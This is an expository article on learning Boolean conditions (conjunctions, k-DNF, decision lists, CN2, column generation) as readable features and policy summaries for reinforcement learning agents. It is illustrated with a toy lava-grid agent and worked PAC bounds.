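# Boolean Concept Learning as a Source of Readable Features for Reinforcement Learning Agents

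## What a Boolean condition is and where an agent can use one

Boolean concept learning means finding a formula, made of AND, OR and NOT over yes/no features, that is true for the examples of a concept and false for everything else. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook on machine learning, gives the standard definition: inferring a Boolean-valued function from training examples of its input and output. Mitchell's example is "bird", which can be treated as a subset of all animals or, equivalently, as a function that returns true for birds and false for other animals.

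A formula of this kind can be short enough to read. This is useful to people who build reinforcement learning agents, because most such agents now choose their actions with neural networks that nobody can read directly. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a safety problem, because people can spot and correct an agent's bad behaviour more easily if they have simple rules that capture it.

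### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment then puts it in a new state and returns a number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021), following the textbook by Sutton and Barto, defines reinforcement learning as the class of methods that use repeated trials and evaluation to search for the policy with the highest expected reward.

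In McCarthy and colleagues' experiment, for example, an agent moves on a five-by-five grid where some cells hold lava. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.9 for taking a short path. Stepping into lava gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. Since most actions bring no immediate reward, the agent needs another way to tell which actions are promising. It can use a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. If the estimates for its actions are good, the agent can choose the action with the highest estimate.

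### Predicates, conditions and concepts

A toy agent makes the vocabulary concrete. It moves on a grid, can go forward, turn left or turn right, and has four yes/no tests on its situation:

- L: there is lava in the cell ahead
- W: there is a wall in the cell ahead
- F: the cell to the left is free
- K: the agent carries a key

A predicate is a single yes/no test on a state. Four predicates allow 16 combinations of answers, but a cell cannot hold both lava and a wall, so L and W are never both true. That removes 4 combinations and leaves 12 states.

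A literal is a predicate or its negation, so L and NOT L are both literals. Literals joined by AND form a conjunction, which some papers call a term. The toy agent can safely move forward when the conjunction NOT L AND NOT W is true. Turning left takes two conjunctions: (L AND F) OR (W AND F). A formula of that shape, conjunctions joined by OR, is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. A single conjunction counts as a DNF too. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) gives the general form:

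$$h(x) = (f_{1,1}(x) \wedge \dots \wedge f_{1,n_1}(x)) \vee \dots \vee (f_{m,1}(x) \wedge \dots \wedge f_{m,n_m}(x))$$

Here x is a state, ∧ is AND, ∨ is OR, and each f is a test that returns 0 or 1. There are m conjunctions, and no test occurs twice in the same one. (NOT L counts as a test of its own in this notation.)

The table shows both formulas at work. Each row covers two states, one with the key and one without, since neither formula mentions K.

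| Cell ahead | Left cell | Moving forward is safe | Turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Free | 1 | 0 |
| Clear | Blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Lava | Free | 0 | 1 |
| Lava | Blocked | 0 | 0 |
| Wall | Free | 0 | 1 |
| Wall | Blocked | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas are false in the fourth and sixth rows, so an agent with only these two would need another rule to choose an action there, perhaps one for turning right.

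A column of 1s and 0s in this table is a concept, which is the set of states to recognise, treated as a function that returns 1 inside the set and 0 outside it. A condition is a formula meant to express the concept, and many conditions can express the same one. L AND F picks out the same toy states as L AND F AND NOT W, since lava ahead rules out a wall, so no example from this grid could distinguish them. On a new map where lava could cover a wall, the two conditions would give different results whenever L, F and W were all true.

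Every concept has a DNF, because one can write each positive state as a conjunction of four literals and join these conjunctions with OR. This method produces a formula for each of the 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 concepts over the toy agent's 12 states, but the formula is just a list of cases and teaches a reader very little. One common restriction is k-DNF, in which each conjunction has at most k literals. Both toy formulas are 2-DNF. The restriction does not limit the number of conjunctions, so a 2-DNF over four predicates may still join up to 32 different ones (8 single literals and 24 pairs).

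A yes/no test on a single pixel, such as whether it is orange, makes a poor predicate because its meaning can change. An orange pixel in the upper left corner may belong to lava, a goal marker or a decoration, and if the agent moves by one cell, the same lava shows up in different pixels. "Lava ahead" keeps its meaning wherever the agent stands. McCarthy and colleagues used both kinds of input. Their network received 4,800 numbers, from an image of 40 by 40 pixels with three colour values each. For the rules, they recorded whether each cell in a three-by-two block in front of the agent held lava, a wall, the goal or nothing. They read those contents straight from the simulator's code, so no one had to recognise lava in a picture. When only raw images are available, the contents can't be read this way, and learning formulas directly fails.

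Predicates also discard information. Two squares at opposite ends of the grid may have the same values for L, W, F and K, in which case no formula over these four can distinguish them, even if the goal is next to one and far from the other. The choice of predicates therefore limits which distinctions the agent can learn before any learning starts.

### Where the idea comes from

According to the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's entry *Concept Learning*, the term started in psychology, and a 1956 book by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin, *A Study of Thinking*, later had a major influence on machine learning. *A Study of Thinking* opens with the observation that people can distinguish millions of colours yet get along with a dozen or so colour names. It explains this by arguing that people categorise, which means they treat things they could tell apart as equivalent and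 respond to the class instead of the individual thing.

In the best-known experiments, the subject faced 81 cards that differed in four attributes, such as the colour and shape of the figures, with three possible values for each. The subject pointed at cards, was told whether each one was an example of the experimenter's rule, and tried to work out the rule. If the rule is a conjunction, each attribute either has one required value out of three or does not matter, so there are 4<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 255 possible rules, excluding the empty rule that accepts every card. Few people can keep track of 255 hypotheses. It is much easier to start from one card that is known to be an example and look for cards that differ from it in a single attribute. If such a card is still an example, that attribute does not matter; otherwise, the rule requires the original card's value.

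*A Study of Thinking* also distinguishes several kinds of category, two of which bear on agents. A functional category groups things by what they are good for, as in "things I can drive this tent stake with". A formal category is defined by the properties its members must have. The toy agent's "turn left" starts out as a functional category, the situations in which turning left is useful. Learning a condition for it means finding a formal category with the same members.

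Psychologists have since found that many everyday categories are hard to define this way. The textbook chapter *Concepts*, by Levering and Kurtz, reviews objections to the classical view, which treats a concept as a set of necessary and sufficient features. Wittgenstein argued that no such set defines "game". A rug could count as furniture but does not quite seem to belong. People also rate 4 as a better example of an even number than 34, although evenness has a precise definition. A Boolean condition is either true or false, so it cannot represent better and worse examples. This works for "lava ahead", because a cell either holds lava or does not. For "the corridor is crowded", the designer has to choose a cutoff, and any arbitrariness in that choice becomes part of the condition.

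The computer scientist Leslie Valiant moved the question from people to machines. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, represents concepts as Boolean functions and asks which classes of formulas a machine can learn in a reasonable number of steps. (He uses "predicate" as another word for "concept", while later work on image-based models often uses "concept" for a single named test such as "lava ahead".) His standard for success has several parts:

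- The running time may grow only polynomially with the number of variables, the size of the formula and the accuracy one asks for.
- With high probability, the learner must return a formula that is close to the right one.
- That formula may never be true where the concept is false. It may miss some positive examples, as long as these make up only a small share of the ones that nature supplies.

The last part makes the standard achievable. A learner can get away with being wrong about situations that hardly ever come up.

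One of Valiant's procedures, which learns DNF formulas without negations, closely resembles the sensible way to play the card game. The learner takes a positive example, blanks out one variable at a time, and asks an oracle, such as a human expert, whether the remaining variables still guarantee a positive example. The variables it cannot remove without losing that guarantee form a new conjunction.

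Valiant had two reasons to care about DNF in particular. He thought people found such formulas especially easy to understand, and in a 1985 follow-up, *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, he added that much larger classes may not be learnable in polynomial time. He based the first reason on an impression and offered no experiment, and Bruner and his co-authors had already noted that adults find concepts with OR in them very hard. His evidence for the second was circumstantial and came partly from cryptography. If good codes exist, some functions that are easy to compute cannot be learned efficiently.

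Valiant also argued that if only simple classes are learnable, the way to teach a complicated concept is to build it up from simpler ones, and a good teacher has to identify and name these intermediate steps. For an agent, "lava ahead" is one such step. Given that predicate, the rule for turning left is two short conjunctions, whereas without it the agent would have to learn to detect lava ahead while also learning the rule.

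### Three uses for a condition

The most direct use of a condition is as the agent's rule for acting. For example, the toy agent turns left whenever (L AND F) OR (W AND F) is true. The formula is then the whole decision, so a reader can check or change it before the agent acts. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) describes one way to learn such rules. The policy is a network with a layer of conjunctions followed by a layer of disjunctions, and a conversion procedure turns it into logical rules after training. For a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the paper includes a proof that the converted network and the rules agree on every input. For a policy that acts partly at random, the rules include the probability of each action.

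A condition can also be a feature in the agent's value function. The agent keeps a weighted sum for each action, and each true condition adds its weight to the sum. In an invented example, the value of going forward is 0.1, plus 0.7 if NOT L AND NOT W holds, and the value of turning left is 0.3, plus 0.4 if (L AND F) OR (W AND F) holds. With a clear cell ahead, going forward is worth 0.8 and turning left 0.3, so the agent goes forward. In front of lava with the left cell free, the values are 0.1 and 0.7, so it turns left. A reader can recognise the situation each condition describes and see from its weight how much it adds to the future reward the agent expects from an action.

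Finally, a condition can describe an agent that someone has already trained. An observer records the agent's states and actions, then fits a formula that predicts the action from the state. The measure of success is fidelity, which is how often the formula predicts the action the agent actually takes. McCarthy and colleagues give the example of a rule that the agent turns if there is lava ahead, or if there is a wall ahead and the left cell is empty. Because the agent keeps its network, a reader can study it this way without making it worse at its task. McCarthy and colleagues make this a main argument for their approach, since earlier attempts to build readable policies had reduced performance.

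Rules that describe an agent's behaviour can sometimes also serve as a policy. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) extracts a set of human-readable rules from a trained network's behaviour. One can then run these rules in the environment and refine them where they do badly. In a Mario game, the refined rules scored about as well as the original agent.

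The effect of a mistake also depends on how the formula is used. If the toy agent acts on a bad formula for "moving forward is safe", it walks into lava. If the same formula is a feature in a value function, it may do little harm, because learning can push its weight towards zero. If the formula is used to describe the agent, the error does not change the agent's behaviour but misleads the reader, who may then approve an agent she would have stopped.

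## Learning a condition from labelled examples

In the simplest setting for finding a condition, the learner receives a sample of states, each with a label: 1 if the state belongs to the concept and 0 if it does not. It then returns a formula from its hypothesis class, which is the set of formulas it may choose from. For the toy agent, the labels could come from the simulator's code, which contains the position of every lava cell, or from a person who watches the agent. (An agent that gets only rewards has no such labels and needs other methods.)

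A larger hypothesis class can express more concepts, but finding a good formula in it takes more examples and often more computation. It therefore makes sense to start with a small class, such as single conjunctions, and move to a larger one only when the concept requires it.

### Elimination for a single conjunction

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes a learner for conjunctions that goes back to Valiant. It starts with all the literals joined by AND. For each positive example, it deletes the literals that are false in that example, and it ignores negative examples. The toy agent has four predicates and so eight literals. For the concept "moving forward is safe", two positive examples are enough:

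| Positive example | Literals left in the conjunction |
|---|---|
| (start) | L, NOT L, W, NOT W, F, NOT F, K, NOT K |
| L=0, W=0, F=1, K=0 | NOT L, NOT W, F, NOT K |
| L=0, W=0, F=0, K=1 | NOT L, NOT W |

The starting formula contains both L and NOT L, so it is false in every state. The first example removes one literal from each such pair, and the four that remain are all true only in that example's state. The second example is also positive but has different values for F and K, so neither can be part of the condition.

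Deleting literals in this way never removes one that belongs to the true conjunction, because a positive example makes all of those literals true. The learner's formula therefore always contains all the right literals, perhaps with some extra ones, so it can only be true where the concept is true. If the learner stops too early, the extra literals make the condition too strict. After the first example, the toy agent would go forward only with a free cell to its left and no key, so it would miss some safe moves but never move into lava.

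The version space, Mitchell's term, is the set of all formulas in the class that agree with every example so far. After the first positive example, it contains 16 formulas, because each of the four remaining literals can be included or left out. After the second, it contains four: NOT L AND NOT W, NOT L alone, NOT W alone, and the empty conjunction, which is true in every state. Elimination returns the most specific of these, meaning the one true in the fewest states.

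Negative examples remove formulas that are too general from the version space. A lava state with label 0 rules out NOT W and the empty conjunction, since both are true there, and a wall state with label 0 rules out NOT L. Only NOT L AND NOT W survives. Elimination had the right formula after the two positive examples, but it took the two negative ones to rule out every other conjunction. The version space also helps to decide which state to label next. After the two positive examples, all four formulas are true whenever the cell ahead is clear, so another label there would add nothing. Their values differ in lava and wall states, so those are the states worth labelling.

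### How many examples are enough

The usual form of Valiant's standard has two parameters, ε for accuracy and δ for the risk of an unlucky sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a formula that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. The framework is therefore called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

The number of examples this takes follows from a short argument, which Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, sets out for any finite class. Call a formula bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of new examples. The chance that a given bad formula agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it agrees with m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. Over n predicates there are 3<sup>n</sup> conjunctions, because each predicate can appear plain, appear negated or be absent. The chance that at least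 one bad conjunction agrees with the whole sample is therefore at most

$$3^n (1-\varepsilon)^m \le 3^n e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for m gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(n \ln 3 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For the toy agent, n = 4. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 × (4.39 + 3.00), or about 74 examples. This is a lot for a world of 12 states because the bound has to cover the worst case. The bound is more useful when n is larger. With 40 predicates there are 2<sup>40</sup> combinations of answers, about a trillion, but about 470 examples are enough. Higher confidence requires relatively few extra examples. For n = 4, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number only from 74 to about 113. Higher accuracy requires more, and lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number from 74 to about 740.

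The bound assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that new examples will come from the same distribution. An agent's experience easily violates these assumptions. Consecutive states in an episode resemble each other, so 74 steps along one corridor may provide little more information than a single example. Taking a few states from each of many episodes comes closer to independent sampling. The distribution also shifts when the agent's behaviour changes, which may well happen once it starts to act on the new condition. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

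The argument also assumes that the labels are correct and that some conjunction expresses the target concept. The second assumption is false for "turn left". Suppose the learner sees a positive example with lava ahead, the left cell free and no key, and another with a wall ahead, the left cell free and a key. Elimination then deletes everything except F, which is also true when the left cell is free and the cell ahead is clear, where the agent should not turn. More examples can't fix this, because no conjunction over these predicates fits the concept. Elimination ignores negative examples, so it returns F without warning, and users should check the result against those examples afterwards.

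### Valiant's method for k-DNF

The right condition for "turn left" is a 2-DNF, (L AND F) OR (W AND F). To learn formulas of this kind, Valiant turns elimination around. The learner starts with every term of at most k literals, joined by OR, and each negative example deletes the terms that are true in it. Positive examples play no part. (Valiant proves this for the mirror-image class, ANDs of short ORs, which one can learn from positive examples alone, and then notes that the dual holds for k-DNF.)

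With k = 2, the toy agent's learner starts with all 32 possible terms. Any state makes exactly four literals and six pairs true, so the first negative example always deletes 10 terms. After that, it depends on the order. In the order shown here, six of the eight possible negative states do all the work:

| Negative example | Terms deleted | Terms left |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ahead, left free, no key | 10 | 22 |
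| Lava ahead, left blocked, key | 9 | 13 |
| Wall ahead, left blocked, no key | 6 | 7 |
| Clear ahead, left free, key | 2 | 5 |
| Lava ahead, left blocked, no key | 1 | 4 |
| Wall ahead, left blocked, key | 1 | 3 |
| Clear ahead, left blocked, key or no key | 0 | 3 |

The three remaining terms are L AND F, W AND F, and L AND W. The first two together form the condition we wanted. The third remains only because a cell never holds both lava and a wall, so no negative example can rule it out. It does no harm on this grid, but on a new map where lava can cover a wall, the agent would turn left whenever it faced such a cell, even with the left cell blocked. In general, impossible combinations of predicates leave terms like this in the formula, and a reader may waste time wondering what they are for. A simple remedy is to drop every term that is true in no positive example. This can also remove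 a correct term that covers only rare states, but the formula then misses only positives that were not in the sample.

Readers face a second problem because the method returns the longest formula that fits. With k = 3, the learner starts with 64 terms, and 13 remain after it processes all eight negative states. These include L AND F AND K and L AND F AND NOT K, both of which L AND F already covers. The formula is true in the right states, but two terms would be enough. The usual fix is to choose a small set of the remaining terms that together cover all positive examples.

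A negative example never deletes a term of the target, so an unfinished formula is true in every positive state and in some negative ones. If the concept is "moving forward is safe", this error is dangerous because the formula labels some unsafe moves as safe. One can avoid this by learning "moving forward is unsafe" instead. That formula may give too many warnings, so its negation is a cautious condition for moving forward.

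Servedio describes the trick behind the method as feature expansion. One treats each short term as a new predicate and runs the simple learner on the longer list, which can contain up to (2n)<sup>k</sup> terms. For k = 2, 4 predicates give 32 terms and 40 predicates give 3,200. The learner also needs more examples. A formula is now any subset of the terms, so the toy agent has 2<sup>32</sup> possible 2-DNFs, and the same bound as before gives about 252 examples instead of 74.

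Limiting the length of the terms keeps the search manageable, but readers usually care more about the number of terms, and learning with a limit on that number is computationally much harder. Rivest cites a result by Kearns, Li, Pitt and Valiant that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can learn DNFs with at most k terms, for k ≥ 2, if it must answer with such a formula. The same concepts can be learned efficiently if the learner may answer from a larger class, the ANDs of ORs with at most k literals each, although the answer may then not be in the form the reader wanted. No efficient method is known for learning DNFs with no limit on either the length or the number of terms.

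### Decision lists and decision trees

Rivest's paper introduced k-decision lists, a class that contains all of k-DNF and is still easy to learn. A decision list is a sequence of rules, each with a term and an output of 0 or 1. A state gets the output of the first rule whose term is true, and the last rule applies to every state. In a k-decision list, each term has at most k literals.

The toy agent's "turn left" needs only single literals in this form:

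1. If NOT F, output 0.
2. Otherwise, if L, output 1.
3. Otherwise, if W, output 1.
4. Otherwise, output 0.

Rivest's learner builds such a list from the top. It looks for a term such that all the examples that make it true have the same label, writes down the term with that label, removes those examples, and repeats the process on the rest. Given all 12 states and only single literals, it must start with NOT F, which is true in six states, all negative. Every other literal is true in both positive and negative states. Once those six states are removed, L is true only in positive states, and so is W. That leaves the case where the cell ahead is clear and the left cell is free, which is negative.

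If some k-decision list fits the whole sample, this greedy procedure can always find a next rule, because the same list also fits any part of the sample. The order in which rules are chosen affects the list's length. Rivest suggests picking the term that explains the most examples, but finding the shortest list is NP-hard. Length also matters for prediction, because a list with a separate rule for every example fits any sample without contradictions but doesn't help the learner predict labels for new states.

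The class contains k-DNF because each term of the DNF can become a rule with output 1, with a default output of 0 at the end of the list. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the outputs gives the opposite concept. The class also contains decision trees in which no path has more than k tests. A tree tests one predicate, then another that may depend on the first result, until it reaches a leaf with an output. Each path to a 1 can be written as a term with at most k literals, so the tree can be written as a k-DNF and therefore also as a k-decision list.

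For example, a tree for "turn left" can test F, then L, then W. Its paths to a 1 give (F AND L) OR (F AND NOT L AND W). The shorter 2-DNF omits the literal NOT L, which appears here only because the tree tests for lava before it tests for the wall.

A list gains its extra power by making each rule depend on the rules before it. In the toy list, the second rule looks like "if there is lava ahead, turn left", but it applies only when the left cell is free, because the first rule handles the other case. To understand the last rule in a list of 20, a reader must keep 19 negated terms in mind. Dash, Günlük and Wei, whose own learner returns DNFs, mention a user study that measured this extra effort. A list suits a concept that is a general pattern with exceptions, since the exceptions can go first. A DNF is better when people need to read and approve each rule on its own.

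### Wrong labels and the CN2 algorithm

All three learners so far treat every label as correct. Suppose one lava state in the sample is mislabelled "safe". Elimination deletes the literal NOT L, which no later example can restore, so the condition becomes NOT W and the toy agent walks into lava.

More data makes this worse. If 1% of labels are wrong, a sample of 74 examples has a 52% chance of containing at least one wrong label, and a sample of 740 has a chance of over 99.9%. Elimination ignores examples wrongly labelled 0, but a large sample will almost certainly contain some wrongly labelled 1, which do damage. The k-DNF learner is instead damaged by examples wrongly labelled 0. If a state with lava ahead and a free left cell gets that label, the learner permanently deletes L AND F. Rivest's learner stops when two examples of the same state have different labels, because no list can fit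 both, and he left learning from noisy labels as an open problem.

Noise of this sort is hard to avoid with agents. A person who labels states will misjudge some of them. If the labels come from the actions of an agent that explores by acting at random one step in a hundred, some labels will be random too.

*The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) presents CN2, which returns a decision list, like Rivest's learner. Unlike that learner, CN2 allows a rule to mislabel some of the training examples it covers, as long as the overall pattern is clear. Its outer loop repeatedly finds one good conjunction, adds a rule that predicts the most common class among the examples the conjunction covers, and removes those examples. When no satisfactory conjunction remains, CN2 adds a default rule that predicts the most common class in the training data.

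The inner loop uses beam search to look for the conjunction. It starts with the empty conjunction, extends it by every possible literal, then repeats this with the results. There are far too many conjunctions to try them all, so it keeps only a fixed number of the best at each stage (15 in the experiments). Two measures guide the search.

The first is entropy, which is low when most of the covered examples belong to one class:

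$$\text{Entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of covered examples in class i. If L AND F covers 50 examples, 49 labelled positive and one mislabelled as negative, the entropy is 0.14, close to the 0 of a perfect rule and far below the 1 of an even split. Clark and Niblett preferred entropy to a simple percentage because it also reflects how the remaining examples are spread across classes. If 70% of the covered examples belong to one class, the rule is easier to improve when the other 30% are all in a single class than when they are split among three. This can matter for an agent with more than two actions.

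The second measure tests whether the pattern could be luck. CN2 compares the number of covered examples in each class, f<sub>i</sub>, with the number e<sub>i</sub> one would expect if the conjunction picked the same number of examples at random:

$$2\sum_i f_i \ln\frac{f_i}{e_i}$$

With two classes, this statistic exceeds about 6.63 only 1% of the time by chance. If a third of the training examples are positive, L AND F scores about 99 and passes despite the wrong label. A rule that covers three examples, all of them positive, scores 6.59 and fails, while one that covers four scores 8.79 and passes. The test prevents the special rules that a strict learner would add for one or two odd examples.

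Clark and Niblett tried CN2 on records of cancer patients from a hospital in Ljubljana. They trained on 70% of the patients, tested on the other 30%, and averaged five runs. They compared CN2 with AQR, their own version of an older rule learner that tries to fit the training data as completely as it can. Size is the total number of attribute tests in the rules. The accuracies are percentages, and the last column is the test accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

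| Task | AQR: training / test | AQR: size | CN2: training / test | CN2: size | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from lymph nodes | 100 / 76 | 76 | 91 / 82 | 12 | 56 |
| Return of breast cancer | 100 / 72 | 208 | 72 / 71 | 4 | 71 |
| Site of primary tumour | 75 / 35 | 562 | 37 / 36 | 19 | 26 |

AQR's rules were much more accurate on the patients it had trained on than on new ones, so a large part of each rule set described chance patterns in the sample. CN2 was about as accurate as AQR on new patients, and more accurate in the lymph node task, with a small fraction of the tests. In the breast cancer task, CN2 found almost nothing significant and did no better than guessing. AQR used 208 tests there and gained only one percentage point, so a reader would have learned almost nothing useful from studying its rules.

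These CN2 figures come from the strictest of the three significance thresholds Clark and Niblett tried. Each task had only 148 to 339 patients, so small differences in accuracy mean little. A simple probabilistic classifier that uses all the attributes at once also did well, with 83% on the lymph node task. CN2 achieves roughly the same accuracy with short rules. It is also easy to adapt, and *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* uses an extended version to summarise trained agents.

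CN2's weakness is that it adds rules one at a time and never revises them. Once it has added a rule and removed the examples that rule covers, it keeps the rule even if a different first rule would have led to a shorter list. It also doesn't indicate how far its answer is from the best one.

### Choosing all the conjunctions together

*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) treats learning the whole DNF as one optimisation problem. The user sets a limit C on complexity, and the algorithm searches for the formula within that limit with the fewest errors on the training data. Each conjunction adds 1 plus the number of its literals to the complexity, so (L AND F) OR (W AND F) has complexity 3 + 3 = 6.

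The objective counts mistakes in a slightly unusual way. A positive example that no conjunction covers adds 1. A negative example adds 1 for every conjunction that covers it, because someone would have to remove all of these to correct the mistake. In symbols, the problem is

$$\min \; \sum_{i \in P} \xi_i + \sum_{i \in Z} \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k$$

subject to

$$\xi_i + \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k \ge 1 \;\; (i \in P), \qquad \sum_k c_k w_k \le C, \qquad w_k \in \{0,1\}$$

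P and Z are the positive and negative examples, K<sub>i</sub> is the set of conjunctions that are true in example i, and c<sub>k</sub> is the cost of conjunction k. The variable w<sub>k</sub> is 1 if conjunction k is in the formula, and ξ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the formula misses positive example i.

Suppose the sample for the toy agent's "turn left" contains each of the 12 states once, four of them positive. With C below 2, even one literal exceeds the limit, and the learner makes four mistakes. With C = 2, it can return F, which covers all four positive states and two negative ones, for a loss of 2. The loss stays at 2 when C is 3, 4 or 5, then drops to 0 at C = 6, when the limit allows the correct formula. Someone who plots loss against C can see how much each increase in length reduces the loss and decide whether the extra length is worth reading.

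The number of possible conjunctions grows exponentially with the number of predicates, so for most real data the full problem is too large to write down. Column generation avoids this by starting with a few conjunctions, or none, and adding new ones only when they can improve the solution. Each round has two steps.

In the first step, a solver finds the best formula from the conjunctions it has so far. It is allowed to use fractions of a conjunction, such as w<sub>k</sub> = 0.5, which makes this step fast. The solution also gives a value μ<sub>i</sub> for each positive example i, which measures how much a new conjunction would gain by covering that example. Each unit of complexity has a penalty λ, which is 0 while there is complexity budget to spare.

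In the second step, a separate optimisation problem searches for the conjunction with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{i \in Z} \delta_i - \sum_{i \in P} \mu_i \delta_i + \lambda c$$

where δ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the conjunction covers example i, and c is its cost. This is the number of negative examples it covers, minus the prices of the positive examples it covers, plus the price of its length. If the lowest value is below zero, the conjunction may improve the formula, and it joins the set. If no conjunction has a value below zero, there is nothing left to add.

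Here is how that goes for the toy agent with C = 10:

- The learner starts with no conjunctions and misses all four positive states, so each has a price of 1. L AND F covers two of them and no negative state, for a value of −2. F alone covers all four but also two negative states, which also makes −2. Several conjunctions tie at this value. Suppose that the solver returns L AND F.
- The lava states now have a price of 0, and the two wall states still have a price of 1. W AND F has a value of −2 and joins the set, while the value of F has risen from −2 to 0.
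- All prices are now 0, so no conjunction can have a value below zero, and the search ends with the correct formula.

L AND W, which is left over from Valiant's method, never enters, even though C = 10 would leave room for it. It covers no examples, so its value is never below zero.

When the search ends in this way and the solution contains no fractions, the formula is the best one within the limit for the training data. If there are fractions, the learner picks the best whole conjunctions from those it has generated. The fractional solution still gives a lower bound on the loss, and so shows how much better any formula could be, which greedy covering does not provide. The guarantee applies only to the training data.

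Wrong labels cause no special trouble here. If one of 50 examples of lava ahead with a free left cell has the wrong label, including L AND F produces one mistake, while leaving it out produces 49. The limit C also keeps the learner from adding conjunctions just to fit odd examples, though the user has to choose C well.

In practice, the second step is the bottleneck. Dash and colleagues could run the full method only on small datasets, up to about 2,000 examples and a few hundred yes/no features. For larger datasets, they lost the guarantee because they set time limits, used a quick search over conjunctions of at most five literals when the solver failed, and drew random subsets of the examples and features for the largest. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) also stops at a time limit, without proof that the result is optimal. *Characterization of Overlap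 in Observational Studies* (2019) uses a beam search to find new conjunctions and picks the final ones greedily, which makes the method closer to CN2.

Dash and colleagues tested their learner on 15 public datasets, none of them from reinforcement learning. They converted numerical features into yes/no tests such as "at most 5" and "more than 5", a step that would also let an agent use quantities such as its distance from the nearest lava. In one experiment, they varied the complexity limit and compared their learner with three others that trade accuracy against simplicity. Their learner was the most accurate throughout the range of complexities on 7 of the 15 datasets, while each of the others was the most accurate throughout on one or two.

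In another experiment, the limit was the one with the best accuracy in cross-validation. The table compares the result with RIPPER, a rule learner built for accuracy, and with a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees and is too large to read. Size is the number of conjunctions plus the number of conditions in them, averaged over ten test splits.

| Dataset | Column generation: accuracy (%) | Size | RIPPER: accuracy (%) | Size | Random forest: accuracy (%) |
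|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0 | 32.0 | 98.2 | 32.9 | 98.8 |
| Heart disease | 78.9 | 11.3 | 79.3 | 16.0 | 82.5 |
| Bank marketing | 90.0 | 9.9 | 89.9 | 56.4 | 88.7 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 85.3 | 93.0 | 84.5 | 177.3 | 86.6 |
| Adult (census data) | 83.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 133.3 | 84.7 |

Tic-tac-toe is the closest of these to the toy agent, because its labels are exact and a short DNF expresses the concept. The task is to tell from a finished board whether X has won. There are eight winning lines of three squares each, and eight conjunctions of three conditions have a total size of 8 × 4 = 32. The learner arrived at this size in every split. On the bank data, the learner matched RIPPER at less than a fifth of the size.

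The conditions in the last two rows are harder to read. A size of around 90 could mean 20 or more conjunctions, and few people would check them all carefully. One can set C lower and accept more mistakes, but this helps only if the predicates are good enough for a short formula to fit. "Turn left" has size 6 because "lava ahead" and "left cell free" were already available as predicates, and no learner in this family can construct them.

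## Learning a condition from reward

Reward gives an agent less information than a label does. Suppose the toy agent faces lava and the cell to its left is free. A learner with labelled examples knows that this state belongs to "turn left". An agent with only reward has to try an action, and if it turns right and gets no reward, it still doesn't know whether turning left would have been better. In *Associative Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling (1994) stresses that reward, unlike the labels in ordinary concept learning, rates only the action the agent took.

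Reward is usually noisy as well. If one action is rewarded 60% of the time and another 40%, the agent has to try each about 48 times before the expected gap between their average rewards is twice its standard error. The learners that delete a literal or a term after a single contrary example would soon delete correct ones.

The agent's choices also determine which states it sees and which actions it learns about, so the bound on the number of examples, which assumes independent samples, no longer holds. If a good action happens to give low rewards a few times, the agent may stop taking it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. To avoid this, the agent has to explore, sometimes taking an action to learn about it even when another looks better.

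### Interval estimation

Kaelbling starts with a simple problem in which, at each step, the agent sees M yes/no inputs, chooses action 0 or 1, and immediately gets a reward of 1 or 0. The chance of a reward depends only on the current inputs and the action, and doesn't change over time. With only two actions, the policy is a Boolean function, so learning it means finding a condition for choosing action 1. Kaelbling also requires that the computation per step not grow with the number of steps, because an agent that slowed down as it gained experience would in effect face a different world.

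Her basic method, interval estimation, ignores the inputs at first. For each action, the agent counts how often it has tried the action (n) and how often it got a reward (x). From these it computes an upper confidence bound on the action's true success rate:

$$ub(x,n) = \frac{\dfrac{x}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}+\dfrac{z}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\dfrac{x}{n}\left(1-\dfrac{x}{n}\right)+\dfrac{z^2}{4n}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

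The agent takes the action with the higher bound. A larger z widens the interval and so leads to more exploration. An untried action has a bound of 1.

Suppose z = 2, action A has succeeded 6 times out of 10, and action B once out of 2. The bounds are 0.83 for A and 0.91 for B, so the agent takes B although its average is lower. If B then fails, its bound drops to 0.80 and the agent goes back to A. A bound can be high because the action is good or because the agent knows little about it, and either is a reason to try it.

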